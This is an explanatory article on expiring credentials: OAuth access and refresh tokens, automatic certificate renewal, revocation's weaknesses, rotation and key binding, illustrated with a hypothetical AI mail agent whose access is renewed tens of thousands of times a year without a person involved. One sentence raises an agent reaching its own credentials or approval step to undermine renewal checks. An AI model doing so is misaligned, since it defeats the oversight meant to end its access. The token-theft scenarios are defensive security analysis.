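# Expiring permissions that renew themselves: automatic refresh, habitual approval and whether expiry still stops anything

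## How an expiring permission is renewed, and who decides

An expiring permission is a right to use a computer system or its data that ends at a stated time unless someone or something renews it. Examples include the certificate a website uses to prove its identity, a phone app's token that works for an hour, and a contractor's account that closes on the last day of the contract. The end date is meant to remove unwanted access without anyone having to remember that the access exists. But software often renews the permission without asking, and when it does ask, people usually say yes. People who design and audit these systems disagree about what the end date still stops in such cases. They now disagree about this for AI agents too, which are programs in which a language model chooses the next action. These agents can hold access to mail or files for months without a person present.

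### Grants, credentials and issuers

A grant is a decision that a person, program or agent may do something, such as read a company's mail. A credential is the token, certificate, key or ticket that a system accepts as proof of the grant. The issuer is the system or body that hands out credentials and can decline to hand out the next one. Renewal means replacing or extending a credential or a grant at or before its expiry. A credential can be renewed without anyone reviewing the grant. When an employee's door card expires, for example, reception gives her a new one without reconsidering whether she should work there.

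A certificate is a statement, signed by its issuer, that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a name, such as a bank's web address. For websites, the issuer is a certificate authority. Browsers reject the certificate after its end date.

A lease is a right held for a stated time that ends unless it is renewed. The computing sense of the word goes back to *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989), which defines a lease as a contract giving its holder "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". The paper's example is a file server whose users keep local copies of files. A workstation that opens a program file might receive a ten-second lease on it, during which the server will not change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation needs the file after that, it must ask the server to extend the lease. If the workstation has crashed and cannot approve a change,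 the server waits for the lease to expire. In a trace of one workstation's activity, ten-second leases gave the server only 4.5% more traffic than leases that never expired.

Access tokens and refresh tokens come from OAuth, a standard that lets one program use another service on a person's behalf. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, sets out the rules. Before OAuth, a person who wanted a printing service to fetch her photos from another site had to give it her password. The printing service then had full access to her account indefinitely, and she could cut it off only by changing the password, which also cut off every other service that used it. OAuth instead gives the printing service an access token, a short-lived credential that is limited to certain uses and sent with each request.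 A refresh token is a longer-lived credential that the program exchanges at the issuer for new access tokens, without the user present. The program never sends the refresh token to the site that holds the photos.

Many services use access tokens that a server can verify without a database lookup. According to the developers' guide *Access Token Lifetime*, this saves work but leaves the service with no direct way to cancel such a token. Services therefore make access tokens short-lived, so the program has to keep exchanging a refresh token for a new one. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) revised OAuth's security advice and deprecated some of its modes, but this exchange remains in everyday use.

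### A mail agent with a 15-minute token

Suppose a company sets up an AI agent to read its incoming mail, sort it and draft replies, using an access token that lasts 15 minutes. The steps below follow Hardt's sequence in outline.

1. The office manager, whose account controls the mailbox, signs in at the issuer's page. The page names the program and lists what it wants to do. She accepts, and that is the grant.
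2. The issuer hands the agent an access token and a refresh token.
3. The agent sends the access token with each request to the mail server. The server checks that the token has not expired and that it covers the request, and returns the mail.
4. After 15 minutes the mail server rejects the token. The agent's software (which may have noted the time and not waited for the rejection) sends the refresh token to the issuer, along with proof of its own identity.
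5. The issuer checks that identity, checks that it gave this refresh token to this agent, and checks that the token is still valid. It returns a new access token, and often a new refresh token too. The agent goes back to step 3.

An agent that works around the clock and renews its permission four times an hour does so 96 times a day, or 35,040 times a year. One that reads mail for eight hours on weekdays, and requests a token only when it needs one, would renew about 8,300 times a year. The renewal interval is also an assumption. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* fixes access tokens at one hour, so an agent running continuously would renew 8,760 times a year. In all three cases, the office manager takes part in step 1 and no person is involved in the renewals that follow.

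Developers can easily build programs that renew access without asking the user. The Ministry of Justice tells its developers to build in the refresh so that users need not sign in again. Google supplies a Java library whose credential object automatically refreshes the access token when it expires. Microsoft's sign-in library for JavaScript adds to every request, by default, the permission that a program needs to receive a refresh token. The consent page describes that permission as "Maintain access to data you have given it access to". Microsoft notes that this line currently appears on every consent page, including those for sign-in methods that provide no refresh token. The office manager sees the line once and learns nothing else about the 35,040 renewals.

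The refresh token also has an end date. Microsoft sets it at 90 days by default for most programs and replaces the token with a new one at each use. Each replacement moves the end date forward, so an agent that calls every 15 minutes never gets near it. This is a sliding expiry, unlike an absolute one, which renewal can't move. The refresh token would expire only if the agent didn't use it for 90 days.

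*OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a draft before the IETF's OAuth working group, holds that refreshing a token does not renew the user's permission. Refresh tokens "do not grant authorization or renew authorization", and only provide new access tokens within the bounds of an authorization that already exists. The draft owes this clarification partly to a reviewer, Vanshaj Singhania, who pointed out on the OAuth WG mailing list that, as long as refresh tokens did not expire, one could easily think of each refresh as a renewal of the user's permission. On Watson's definition, the mail agent has renewed its access token 35,040 times without ever renewing its permission. That is correct, and it is worse news for anyone who relied on the 15-minute limit. As Watson observes, the 2012 standard has no binding rule on when refresh tokens expire and describes them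 only as "typically long-lasting". If the office manager's grant had no end date, she cannot tell from the access token's short expiry how long the agent will go on reading the mail.

### What a renewal can demand

An issuer can make renewal as easy or as hard as it wishes. Four demands cover most designs, and a system can combine them.

- Possession of the last credential. The holder shows that it still has the token it received last time. For programs that cannot keep a secret, such as an app on somebody's phone, OAuth often has little else to go on.
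- Proof of identity. The holder shows that it is the program to which the issuer gave the token, usually with a password or a cryptographic key of its own. Hardt makes this compulsory for any program that has such credentials.
- A passing policy check. The issuer consults some rule or record: whether the account is still open, whether the holder still belongs to the right team, or whether the device asking is in good order. For the last of these it may want attestation, which is signed evidence about the device or software making the request.
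- A person's judgement. Somebody sees who is asking and for what, and answers yes or no. Hardt asks for this at the first grant, where the user should learn the program's identity, the scope of its request and how long the access would last. A program can also return to the user later. Watson suggests prompting her, the next time she is at the screen, when its access is about to run out.

An agent that is running normally will always pass a check of possession or identity, because it received its token 15 minutes ago and its key is stored in its configuration. These checks can catch a thief, but they cannot detect that the company no longer wants its mail read, since that decision changes nothing about the agent. A policy check can detect it if somebody has updated the record that the issuer consults. Only a person can take into account a reason that nobody has written down yet, and only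 if they stop to think of it.

The count of 35,040 therefore overstates the scrutiny, because an issuer that checks the same unchanged record every 15 minutes has in effect checked it only once. The count does show how many times the issuer could withhold the next token if it had a reason to.

### Refusal and lapse

A permission can go unrenewed through refusal or lapse. In a refusal, the issuer or an approver declines the renewal request. In a lapse, the permission ends because nobody renewed it, which requires no action from anyone.

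Expiry is meant to end access without anyone having to act, which is its advantage over every other way of removing access. Suppose the mail project ends in March, the office manager moves to another post, and nobody gives the agent another thought. If a person had to renew the agent's access each month, it would be gone by April because nobody would remember to renew it. With automatic renewal, the agent makes its usual 96 requests the next day, the issuer finds nothing in its records against them, and the agent keeps reading the mail.

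| What happens | If a person must renew each month | If software renews every 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody forgets the agent | Access ends within the month | Access continues |
| The agent crashes for good | Access ends within the month | Access ends when the refresh token runs out |
| Someone objects and tells the issuer to refuse | Access ends at the next renewal at the latest | Access ends within 15 minutes |
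| Someone objects and does nothing about it | Access ends, unless another person renews it | Access continues |

Automatic renewal does better in the third row because it gives a refusal more frequent chances to take effect. It does worse in the first and last rows, where it is the company that does nothing.

The second row is the case for which Gray and Cheriton designed leases, and automatic renewal does no harm there. Their leases expired when the holder failed to renew them. A crashed workstation could not ask for an extension, and the server needed a time after which it could safely proceed. They also saw the danger of a permanent lease. The Andrew file system, from the same period, had moved from leases of zero length to leases that in effect never ended, and it could no longer guarantee correct copies after a communications failure. Someone who puts an end date on an agent's access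 to the mail usually wants that access to end if the company that granted it does nothing. The two purposes are easy to confuse because the same date on the same token appears to serve both, but automatic renewal removes the protection against an inattentive owner and leaves only the protection against a crashed holder.

Microsoft's list of events that end a refresh token shows how much someone may have to do to refuse renewal. For a program that runs on a server and has its own credentials, as the mail agent would, the token survives when the user's password expires, when she changes it, and when she resets it herself. An administrator's password reset ends the token if he makes it in either of two Microsoft management consoles, but not in a third. An explicit revocation by the user or an administrator always ends it. The password's expiry is itself a lapse of the old kind, but it has no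 effect on the token.

An expiring permission can fail to lapse in two ways. The first, described so far, is that software renews it without asking anyone. This can happen even where the rules appear to require a person. For programs that run inside a web page, Microsoft's refresh tokens expire after 24 hours, and renewal doesn't extend that limit. The program must then send the browser through an interactive sign-in again, but users don't have to enter their credentials and, by Microsoft's account, usually notice no more than the page reloading.

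Expiry can also fail to stop anything because people renew by habit. A service that issues no refresh tokens makes the user sign in again whenever the access token expires. *Access Token Lifetime* recommends this for services that want their users to know which programs have access, but says it is the option most likely to frustrate them. It also prevents a program from working continuously while the user is away, which is most of the reason to have a mail agent. With a 15-minute token, the office manager would get 96 requests a day and would hardly consider each one. Fewer requests would help, but a monthly email or a quarterly access review (a periodic exercise in which people confirm or remove existing access) still lets her renew an arrangement that has worked so far by pressing a button. If she presses it without thinking, the access continues just as it would have under automatic refresh.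 How often approvers refuse is a question of fact that the theory of expiry cannot settle.

### Five views of what is left

Five views have formed on what an expiring permission can still stop, and on what would make it stop more.

- Refusing renewal is a better stop than revocation (cancelling a credential before its end date), because the issuer needs only to withhold the next credential and does not have to reach every machine that still accepts the old one.
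- Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential and stop nothing else, since the rightful holder always gets another.
- A grant needs a fixed end date that no renewal can move, and beyond that date a new consent from a person.
- Machines may renew as often as they like, provided that each renewal depends on a fresh check of the holder and its circumstances.
- Access should come with a task and end with it, so that there is nothing to renew.

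These views differ first on whether refusal is enough. Those who favour refusing renewal, or checking each one by machine, accept a system in which access continues unless a person or a rule refuses it. Those who favour fixed end dates or access per task want access to go back to ending when nobody acts, and accept that this will sometimes cut off an agent that was doing useful work. Watson expects these interruptions to fall hardest on users of programs that run in the background and rely on an inbox, as the mail agent does.

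They also differ on who should decide, and on what evidence. A renewal decision is fresh if it rests on current evidence and could be a refusal. It is independent if it comes from someone or something that the holder does not control, and does not repeat an earlier approver's reasoning. A machine can check current records every 15 minutes, which no person will do, but it can check only the records it has. A person can ask whether the company still needs the agent, but may not do so, and may rely on whoever approved the agent before. For an AI agent, independence also depends on whether the agent can reach the credentials or the approval step used to renew its permission. If it can, it could undermine the independence of the issuer's 35,040 checks a year.

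## The view that refusing renewal is a better stop than revocation

People who hold this view accept that software renews most credentials without asking anyone. They argue that refusing renewal is still an easier way for the issuer to end access. Revocation works only if every machine that might accept the credential is notified and acts on the notice. If the issuer stops renewing the mail agent's token, the token expires and nobody has to notify the mail server.

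### Leases and recent evidence

Gray and Cheriton proposed refusing renewal as a way to save network traffic. Every workstation in their system read the same commands and libraries, which accounted for almost half the reads in their trace and none of the writes. If each workstation held its own lease on such a file, the server would have to contact all of them before installing a new version, and then process all the replies. In their proposal, the server instead extends everyone's leases by sending one message to the whole network at regular intervals. To replace a file, the server drops the lease that covers it from the next message, waits for the old lease to run out, and writes the new version. The server does not need a list of leaseholders.

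Asking many workstations to give up their leases may be no faster than waiting for the leases to expire, because at least one workstation is likely to be unreachable and the server would have to wait for its lease to expire anyway. The same reasoning favours refusing renewal in larger systems, because a cancellation that must reach everyone isn't complete until it reaches the recipient that is hardest to reach.

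The scheme relies on clocks, so a workstation whose clock runs slow will keep using a lease after it has expired on the server. Gray and Cheriton also noticed that a workstation could request extensions early to avoid a delay later, and that an idle one would then keep extending leases on files it was not using. In 1989 the result was extra traffic and some needless waiting. The forgotten mail agent likewise keeps renewing its access to a mailbox.

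Rivest (1998), in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?*, applied similar reasoning to certificates. In his example, Alice has a certificate that entitles her to request a confidential company memo from Bob. If the company fires her, the certificate is still in date. The standard remedy was a revocation list, a signed list of cancelled certificates that the issuer published every week or so and that Bob had to download and check. Rivest thought this made the certificate nearly worthless as a promise, because it was good until its end date "unless, of course, you hear that it has been revoked".

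He proposed that Bob should decide how recent Alice's evidence must be, since Bob bears the loss if he wrongly accepts it. An electronic badge reader at the door of a sensitive room might require proof of employment no more than a day old, which a weekly list cannot supply. Alice would then have to get that proof from the issuer, most simply as a new certificate. If the company has just fired her, she cannot get one, and Bob would turn her away for lack of recent proof.

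Rivest also wanted each certificate to carry an intermediate date. The issuer would guarantee the certificate until that date, and from then until the final expiry it would be probably good, so Bob could accept it for something minor and ask for a newer one when more was at stake. Rivest handled stolen keys separately, through bureaus that would certify that nobody had reported a given key lost. In his design, a fresh certificate is meant to show that the issuer still stands by its statement, not to limit what a thief can do.

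### How a web certificate renews itself

Websites now renew certificates through the Automated Certificate Management Environment (ACME) protocol, and the best-known program that uses it is Certbot. In *Long Live Short-Lived Certificates!*, Hancock (2025) counted 5.3 million Certbot installations, which maintain 29 million certificates for 42 million domains. Hancock manages Certbot at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

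The program on the web server, called the client, first creates an account with a certificate authority and a cryptographic key for that account. To get a certificate for a domain name, it sends the authority a request signed with the account key. The authority replies with a challenge, a task that only someone in control of the name should be able to do. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, accepts three kinds of proof. The client can place a token from the authority at a set address on the website, complete a special form of encrypted connection, or publish the token in the domain's DNS records. DNS is the directory that computers use to turn names into network addresses, and in most cases only the domain's owner can edit the entries for a name. If the authority finds the proof when it checks from outside, it signs a certificate that ties the name to the site's key, and the client installs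 the certificate.

A renewal repeats the same steps and produces a new certificate with later dates. The authority can skip the challenge if it validated the name recently. By default, Let's Encrypt relies on a past validation for 30 days. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* recommends that a client renew about two thirds of the way through a certificate's life. The client can also check ACME Renewal Information, a service through which Let's Encrypt can tell clients to renew early. Once the client is running, nobody at the website takes part in renewal.

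### Why browsers miss revocations

An authority has two standard ways to cancel a certificate before its end date. It can add the certificate's serial number to a revocation list, or it can use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to answer a browser's enquiry about a single certificate while the page loads. Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues (2012) explain in *Towards Short-Lived Certificates* why neither protected people well. Lists grew to megabytes, so browsers kept old copies. OCSP enquiries delayed the page, by more than a tenth of a second in 91.7% of the lookups in an earlier study, and showed the authority which sites a person was visiting.

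The more serious weakness is that most browsers treated a certificate as good when the revocation check got no answer. They had a practical reason, since airport Wi-Fi, for example, may require a traveller to open a payment page before she can reach anything else, including the server that could vouch for that page's certificate. But a bad certificate is mainly useful to someone who can intercept a visitor's connection to a site, and that person can also block the check, so it fails when it is most needed.

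An end date does not have this problem, because it is in the certificate itself and the browser needs only a clock to enforce it. Some users click through the browser's warning about an expired certificate, and Topalovic and colleagues recommended that browsers not let them.

Certificate authorities also give wrong answers. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and its OCSP server went on reporting certificates as good well after the attack. Browser makers had to send out software updates to block the fraudulent certificates, and several smartphone makers had still not done so when Topalovic and colleagues wrote. By then Google had announced that Chrome would stop making OCSP checks and would instead carry a list of revoked certificates, which Google compiled and delivered with updates. The list could leave out certificates revoked for administrative reasons.

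Thirteen years later, the industry's own rule-making body described revocation in much the same terms. The CA/Browser Forum is a voluntary association of certificate authorities and browser makers. Any authority that wants browsers to trust it must follow the Forum's requirements, one of which is to revoke certain certificates within 24 hours. In the explanation published with the Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), the proposers conceded that authorities do not revoke every problematic certificate and miss deadlines even when everyone knows which certificates are affected. The proposers called the enforcement of end dates "incredibly reliable" by comparison. Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service in August 2025 and now publishes revocations only as lists.

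### Stopping the supply

Topalovic and colleagues built a prototype of a system that refuses renewal. A site would buy a year's service and receive a web address, from which a program on its server would download a new certificate every day. Each certificate would be valid for four days. To revoke, the authority "simply stops reissuing", and any certificates the site still holds expire within four days. In the prototype, the authority kept either a template for each customer, which it signed on demand, or a batch of certificates signed in advance. To cut off a customer, it deleted the template or the batch, and the site's next request failed.

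They chose four days because browsers typically kept an OCSP answer for about that long. A revocation could take days to reach someone whose browser had recently received a good answer, so the short certificate was no worse than revocation working as designed, and much better than revocation when an attacker interfered with the check. It also needed no change to browsers. Markham (2014), in *Short-lived certs*, made a similar argument to Mozilla's security mailing list for a three-day certificate. An attacker with a fraudulent one-year certificate can capture a valid OCSP answer and present it with the certificate until the answer expires. If the answer lasts three days, the risk is similar to that of a fraudulent three-day certificate that can't be checked for revocation.

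At the time, the Forum's rules required every certificate to include an address for checking its revocation status. The rules now exempt short-lived certificates, which Ristić, in *Consider Short-Lived Certificates*, describes as lasting up to seven days. Let's Encrypt issues them for 160 hours, eight hours under that limit. It reports in *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* that it issued the first to itself in February 2025 and immediately revoked it to observe the whole life cycle. That test certificate still carried an OCSP address, but Let's Encrypt announced that its six-day certificates would carry no OCSP or revocation-list address. A browser that receives one has no address for checking whether it has been revoked, so the authority's practical way to cut off the holder is to issue no more certificates.

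Let's Encrypt says it offers six-day certificates because revocation is unreliable. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* explains that when a site's key leaks, visitors may remain exposed until the certificate expires, which can take 90 days. Site owners have to opt in, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make six days the default because many are not ready to depend on such frequent renewals. But it requires short-lived certificates for IP addresses, because these change hands more often than domain names and their certificates go out of date sooner.

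### The schedule and the delay

Apple proposed the Forum's ballot, which cut the maximum lifetime of ordinary web certificates in stages from 398 days to 47. Of the 30 authorities that voted, 25 were in favour and five abstained. All four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) were in favour. Rivest wanted the party that accepts a certificate to decide how recent it must be. Web visitors don't make that decision, but the browser makers made a version of it for them, with the issuers' agreement. Let's Encrypt is shortening its certificate lifetimes sooner than the limit requires.

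| From | Longest lifetime the Forum allows | Let's Encrypt's default |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 90 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 90 days |
| 10 February 2027 | 200 days | 64 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 64 days |
| 16 February 2028 | 100 days | 45 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 45 days |

Site owners who want shorter certificates now can choose 45 days, an option since May 2026, or 160 hours.

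How long a refused site keeps a working certificate depends on the certificate's lifetime and on how long the site waits before renewing. The site has the full lifetime left if the authority decides to refuse just after a renewal, and only the remainder of the old certificate if it decides just before the next renewal is due. Let's Encrypt advises renewing a 160-hour certificate every two to three days. With renewal every three days, at least 88 hours remain, so a refusal takes effect after 88 to 160 hours, or roughly four to seven days. For a 90-day certificate renewed after 60 days, the range is 30 to 90 days.

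| Certificate | When the site renews | Access left after the decision to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days (the 2012 proposal) | Every day | 3 to 4 days |
| 160 hours | Every 2 to 3 days | 88 to 160 hours |
| 45 days | After 30 days | 15 to 45 days |
| 90 days | After 60 days | 30 to 90 days |

These figures weaken the case for refusing renewal as most of the web practises it. Revocation, if it worked, would take effect within a day or a few days, while a site refused renewal of a 90-day certificate can keep using the old one for at least a month. The view holds for certificates that last a few days and access tokens that last a few minutes.

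An issuer also can't freely shorten the delay, because the minimum delay protects the site if the issuer's servers fail. If Let's Encrypt's servers went down, a site with a 160-hour certificate would have at least 88 hours before its visitors saw warnings. Topalovic and colleagues considered an attacker who floods the authority with traffic so that nobody can renew, and were reassured that the attacker would have to keep this up for days. But an agent with a 15-minute token stops within 15 minutes of the issuer's server going down.

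Shorter lifetimes let a refusal to renew take effect sooner, but they also make lapses rarer, because they leave fewer owners renewing by hand. *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that Let's Encrypt chose 90 days in 2015 because this was short enough to encourage site owners to automate and long enough for them to renew by hand. Let's Encrypt now advises against renewing by hand at all. On the blog Unmitigated Risk (2017), a certificate vendor objected that frequent renewal was "a scary prospect" for the people who run company systems, and automation was the answer to that fear.

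### What the authority checks

Refusing renewal is a better way to deliver a decision to end a permission, but someone or something still has to make that decision. The record of revocation is discouraging on this point. An authority that fails to revoke a certificate it knows to be bad has trouble deciding and acting, as well as notifying browsers. It could just as easily let the next automatic renewal go through.

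At renewal, certificate authorities reliably check only whether the applicant controls the domain. A shop that takes payment and sends no goods passes this check, and so does a site that the company meant to close two years ago. The site's software will keep renewing the certificate for as long as the server runs. Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* quotes the security researcher Scott Helme as saying that "once you're automated, the validity period really isn't relevant any more". He meant this as encouragement, since six-day certificates had taken him no extra work. But it is equally true of the forgotten site, whose software renews a six-day certificate as easily as a 90-day one.

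A change of domain ownership is the case in which the renewal check works. The Forum's proposers described a certificate as a record of facts on the day of issue, and those facts are more likely to have changed the older the certificate is. When a domain passes to someone else, the previous owner can no longer complete the challenge, so the authority refuses the request even if nobody has reported the sale and the new owner has done nothing. This is the best evidence for the view, because the refusal happens automatically.

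It may take a long time, however, because an authority can rely on an old validation. A CA/Browser Forum proposal (2026) gives the present limit on reusing a domain validation as 200 days. A previous owner who validated just before the sale could therefore obtain a 200-day certificate up to 200 days later, and still hold a valid one some 400 days after losing the domain. With Let's Encrypt's default settings, the worst case is 120 days, made up of 30 days of reuse and a 90-day certificate. In March 2029 the Forum's limits will be 10 days for reuse and 47 for certificates, or 57 days in total. Let's Encrypt plans to cut its reuse period to seven hours in February 2028, when the worst case for its default certificates will be a little over 45 days.

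### A validation that stands

Shorter reuse periods make clients prove control of a domain more often, which has created demand for an easier proof. Proof through DNS is awkward to automate because the client needs a password or key that lets it edit the domain's records, and in a large company copies of that key end up on many servers. Frank (2026), in *DNS-PERSIST-01*, described Let's Encrypt's planned remedy. The owner publishes one DNS record that names the certificate authority and the ACME account allowed to request certificates for the domain. The client never has to change the record, and at each renewal the authority looks it up and finds the permission still there.

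The permission in a persistent DNS TXT record lasts indefinitely unless the owner adds a limit. Heurich, Birge-Lee and Slaughter (2026), in *Automated Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Challenge for Persistent DNS TXT Record Validation*, the draft standard for the method, warn that such a record may keep authorising certificates long after the owner stops wanting them. To end the permission, somebody has to remember to delete the record or, in an emergency, shut down the ACME account.

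The owner can also write an end date into the record, after which the authority must not use the record for new validations. This would be an absolute expiry if the owner left it alone. But Heurich and colleagues advise owners to replace the date automatically during certificate renewal, so that renewals do not fail unexpectedly. Following this advice turns the fixed date into a sliding one. It also requires the owner to let a program edit the DNS records again, the permission the method was meant to take away.

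Other features of the draft also remove chances to notice a problem. An authority may look up the record and approve a request without issuing a challenge, and Heurich and colleagues note that this removes an exchange that might have exposed a stolen account key. Some authorities may let one record cover a whole customer relationship. Accounts the customer adds later then gain the right to request certificates, even if they did not exist when the owner published the record.

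A standing record loses little in practice for a site whose automation works. Under the older method a script produced the fresh proof, and running it made the owner no more likely to reconsider the site. The check also still catches most sales, because a buyer who sets up new DNS records leaves the old permission behind, although one who takes over the existing records inherits it. More is lost when something breaks, because a DNS password that had expired, or that somebody had cancelled when an employee left, used to stop the renewals of a neglected site. With a standing record they continue, and the ACME account key becomes the thing to protect.

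The Forum approved this kind of validation unanimously in October 2025. Let's Encrypt aimed to offer it in the second quarter of 2026 but missed that target. In the forum thread *Dns-persist-01 deployment status and timeline*, users report that it works only in the test environment. A later reply, apparently from Let's Encrypt's staff, says deployment will wait until the draft's editors resolve a question about what the record should contain.

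### Who can refuse

Topalovic and colleagues presented short certificates as a way to return power to the certificate authorities. Once Chrome relied on Google's own list, Google decided which revocations counted, and an authority could no longer cancel a certificate for ordinary reasons such as an unpaid bill. With short certificates, an authority can cut off a customer for any reason by declining to reissue, without involving the browser makers. A site in a payment dispute stops working within the same few days as a fraudulent one. Short lifetimes also shift the burden in a dispute, because the site owner needs the authority's cooperation every few days and can no longer carry on just because the authority hasn't acted.

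An authority's power to refuse renewal is limited because a refused site can apply to another authority. Topalovic and colleagues write that browsers typically trust hundreds of authorities in advance, any of which could issue a certificate for almost any name. A site is cut off from the web only if every authority it could turn to refuses it. The view is much stronger inside a company. If the mail server accepts tokens from a single issuer, one refusal ends the mail agent's access. If the company has connected its mail to several issuers, or left the agent an older password that still works, refusing to renew the token may achieve nothing.

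Many refusals did come at once in 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February, Western governments imposed sanctions, and some Russian sites could not renew their certificates with foreign authorities. Press accounts at the time attributed this partly to payments, which authorities in the sanctioning countries could no longer take. Once a site's certificate expired, ordinary browsers warned its visitors. The sanctions were aimed at the Russian state and economy and had nothing to do with whether a site controlled its domain or had lost its key, but the refusals worked as the theory predicts, without anyone having to reach the visitors' browsers.

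Russia's Ministry of Digital Development responded in March 2022 by setting up a national certificate authority that offered organisations free replacements through the government's online services portal. Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge did not add it to the authorities they trust, but the browser made by the Russian technology company Yandex did. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, moved to the new certificates and asked customers either to use a browser that accepted them or to install the national authority's root certificate on their devices. For those customers, the foreign refusals no longer stopped anything. They were also newly exposed, because whoever controls a root certificate can sign a certificate for any website, and a device that trusts the root will generally accept it.

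## The view that short lifetimes protect against theft and stop nothing else

Expiry limits a token's legitimate holder only if someone refuses renewal. People who hold the theft view point out that the issuer usually gives the next token to whoever properly holds the last one. On their account, a 15-minute access token protects the company against someone who copies it but does nothing to limit the mail agent itself, which gets a new one 96 times a day.

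Flanagan (2024), in *Token Lifetimes and Security in OAuth 2.0*, gives the usual version of this view. A thief who takes only the access token can use it for the short time before it expires, but one who also takes the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens. The legitimate user does not have to sign in again when an access token expires. *Security Is a Spectrum*, a guide from Duende Software, which sells software for issuers, explains that signing in every 15 minutes would be unacceptable in most applications. Refresh tokens let issuers keep access tokens short-lived without requiring users to sign in that often.

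### How access tokens leak

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. The program sends its token with every request, so there are many chances to copy it. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe an attacker who breaks into the server that accepts the tokens, or who can only read its logs. Another attacker tricks a user or administrator into pointing the program at a counterfeit mail server, which then receives the token.

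These attacks don't capture the refresh token, because the program sends it only to the issuer. Flanagan adds that a thief who wants to keep access must steal a new access token each time the old one expires, and each theft is another chance for someone to notice. A thief targeting the mail agent would need 96 thefts a day.

### The refresh exchange

The mail agent's refresh follows the steps in Hardt's standard. The standard lets the program request a narrower scope (the list of things the new access token covers) than the user originally approved, but not a wider one. If the issuer returns a new refresh token, the program must discard the old one, but the issuer does not have to revoke it.

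Hardt gives a practical reason for requiring a program to prove its identity. Suppose one supplier runs the mail agent for 400 companies and a thief copies all 400 refresh tokens from its server. The issuer could cancel the tokens one at a time, but it is much quicker to disable the supplier's program or change its password, which makes all the stolen tokens useless to the thief. This defends against theft, and it also lets an issuer shut out a supplier it no longer trusts.

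### Rotation and reuse detection

Programs on a phone or laptop usually cannot keep a password secret. For these programs, Hardt suggested refresh token rotation, and Lodderstedt and colleagues now require either rotation or binding the token to a key. With rotation, the issuer replaces the refresh token each time a program uses it and cancels the old one, but keeps a record that both belong to the same grant. If someone presents a cancelled token, two parties probably hold copies of it.

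Suppose the mail agent runs on the office manager's laptop and refreshes its token at 10:00. At 10:05 a thief copies the refresh token and uses it. The issuer gives the thief a new refresh token and cancels the agent's copy. At 10:15 the agent presents the cancelled token. The issuer can't tell which party is honest, so it revokes the refresh token now in use, which is the thief's. If the thief refreshed again at 10:14, and the mail server checks tokens without consulting the issuer, his last access token works until 10:29, which gives him 24 minutes of access. The agent has no working token until the office manager consents again.

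The outcome differs if the thief waits. Suppose the agent refreshes at 10:15 as usual and the thief tries his copy at 10:20. The issuer rejects it and revokes the agent's current refresh token. The thief gets no access, but the agent can no longer refresh and loses its own access at 10:30.

Rotation detects a theft only when both the thief and the legitimate client use the token. If the office manager closes her laptop at five on Friday and opens it at nine on Monday, a thief who copied the refresh token on Friday evening has up to 64 hours before the agent presents its cancelled copy. If the company has stopped using the agent and nobody has revoked its grant, reuse detection fails entirely. Expiry was supposed to remove such forgotten grants, but the thief can use this one as its legitimate holder could, for as long as the issuer keeps renewing it.

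Rotation can also lock out a legitimate holder when there is no thief. Duende Software describes a connection that drops after the issuer sends the new refresh token but before the program receives it. The issuer has already cancelled the old token, so the user is locked out. If one reply in 10,000 went missing, an agent refreshing 35,040 times a year would be locked out three or four times. Duende's software therefore reuses the same refresh token by default, and the company thinks rotation is often worse in practice. Its position is easier to defend for programs that can prove their identity in another way, since Lodderstedt and colleagues require rotation or binding only for those that cannot.

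After a lockout of this kind, the program must send the user back to the consent page. The user then gets to decide about the access again, but only because a message got lost.

### Binding a token to a key

A token bound to a key is useless to someone who has only the token. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe the steps:

1. The program holds a cryptographic key, and the issuer records in or alongside the token which key belongs with it.
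2. When the program uses the token, it also proves that it has the key, without revealing the key itself.
3. The server that receives the token checks the proof against the recorded key, and makes sure that nobody can copy the proof and use it again.

Two methods are used to bind a token to a key held by the program. With mutual TLS, the program proves it has the key through its encrypted connection to the server. With Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the program signs a short statement and sends it with the request. Both methods can bind refresh tokens as well as access tokens.

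Binding a token to a key protects better than a short lifetime against a thief who has read the mail server's logs, because he can't use the token at all, instead of having 15 minutes to use it. The legitimate program has to protect the key but otherwise works as before. Binding fails if the thief takes the key too, and Lodderstedt and colleagues name corrupted software on the program's own side as a leading example of how this can happen.

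A company can keep the key in a hardware module so that nobody can copy it. An intruder on the machine can still use the key, but only while the machine is running and he can reach it. This restricts him much more on a laptop that is switched off at night than on a server that runs a mail agent around the clock.

| Measure | Thief with a copied access token | Thief with a copied refresh token | Legitimate holder |
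|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute access token | Has up to 15 minutes | Can keep getting new access tokens | Renews without interruption |
| Proof of the program's identity | Still has up to 15 minutes | Gets nothing without the program's password or key | Renews without interruption |
| Rotation with reuse detection | Still has up to 15 minutes | Has access until the holder next refreshes, plus the life of his last access token | Needs a new consent after a detected theft or a lost reply |
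| Binding both tokens to a key | Gets nothing without the key | Gets nothing without the key | Must keep a key, then renews without interruption |

The last column supports the theft view. In normal running, none of these measures ever ends the legitimate holder's access.

### The size of the window

A thief who copies a 15-minute access token can use it until it expires. He has 15 minutes if he copies it as soon as it is issued, and 7.5 minutes on average if the theft is equally likely at any moment in the token's lifetime.

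The average applies only if the agent keeps each token until it expires. An agent that fetches a new token after 10 minutes always carries one with at least five minutes left, and a thief would get 10 minutes on average. A thief who can watch the mail server continuously gets even more time, because he can take each new token as it arrives.

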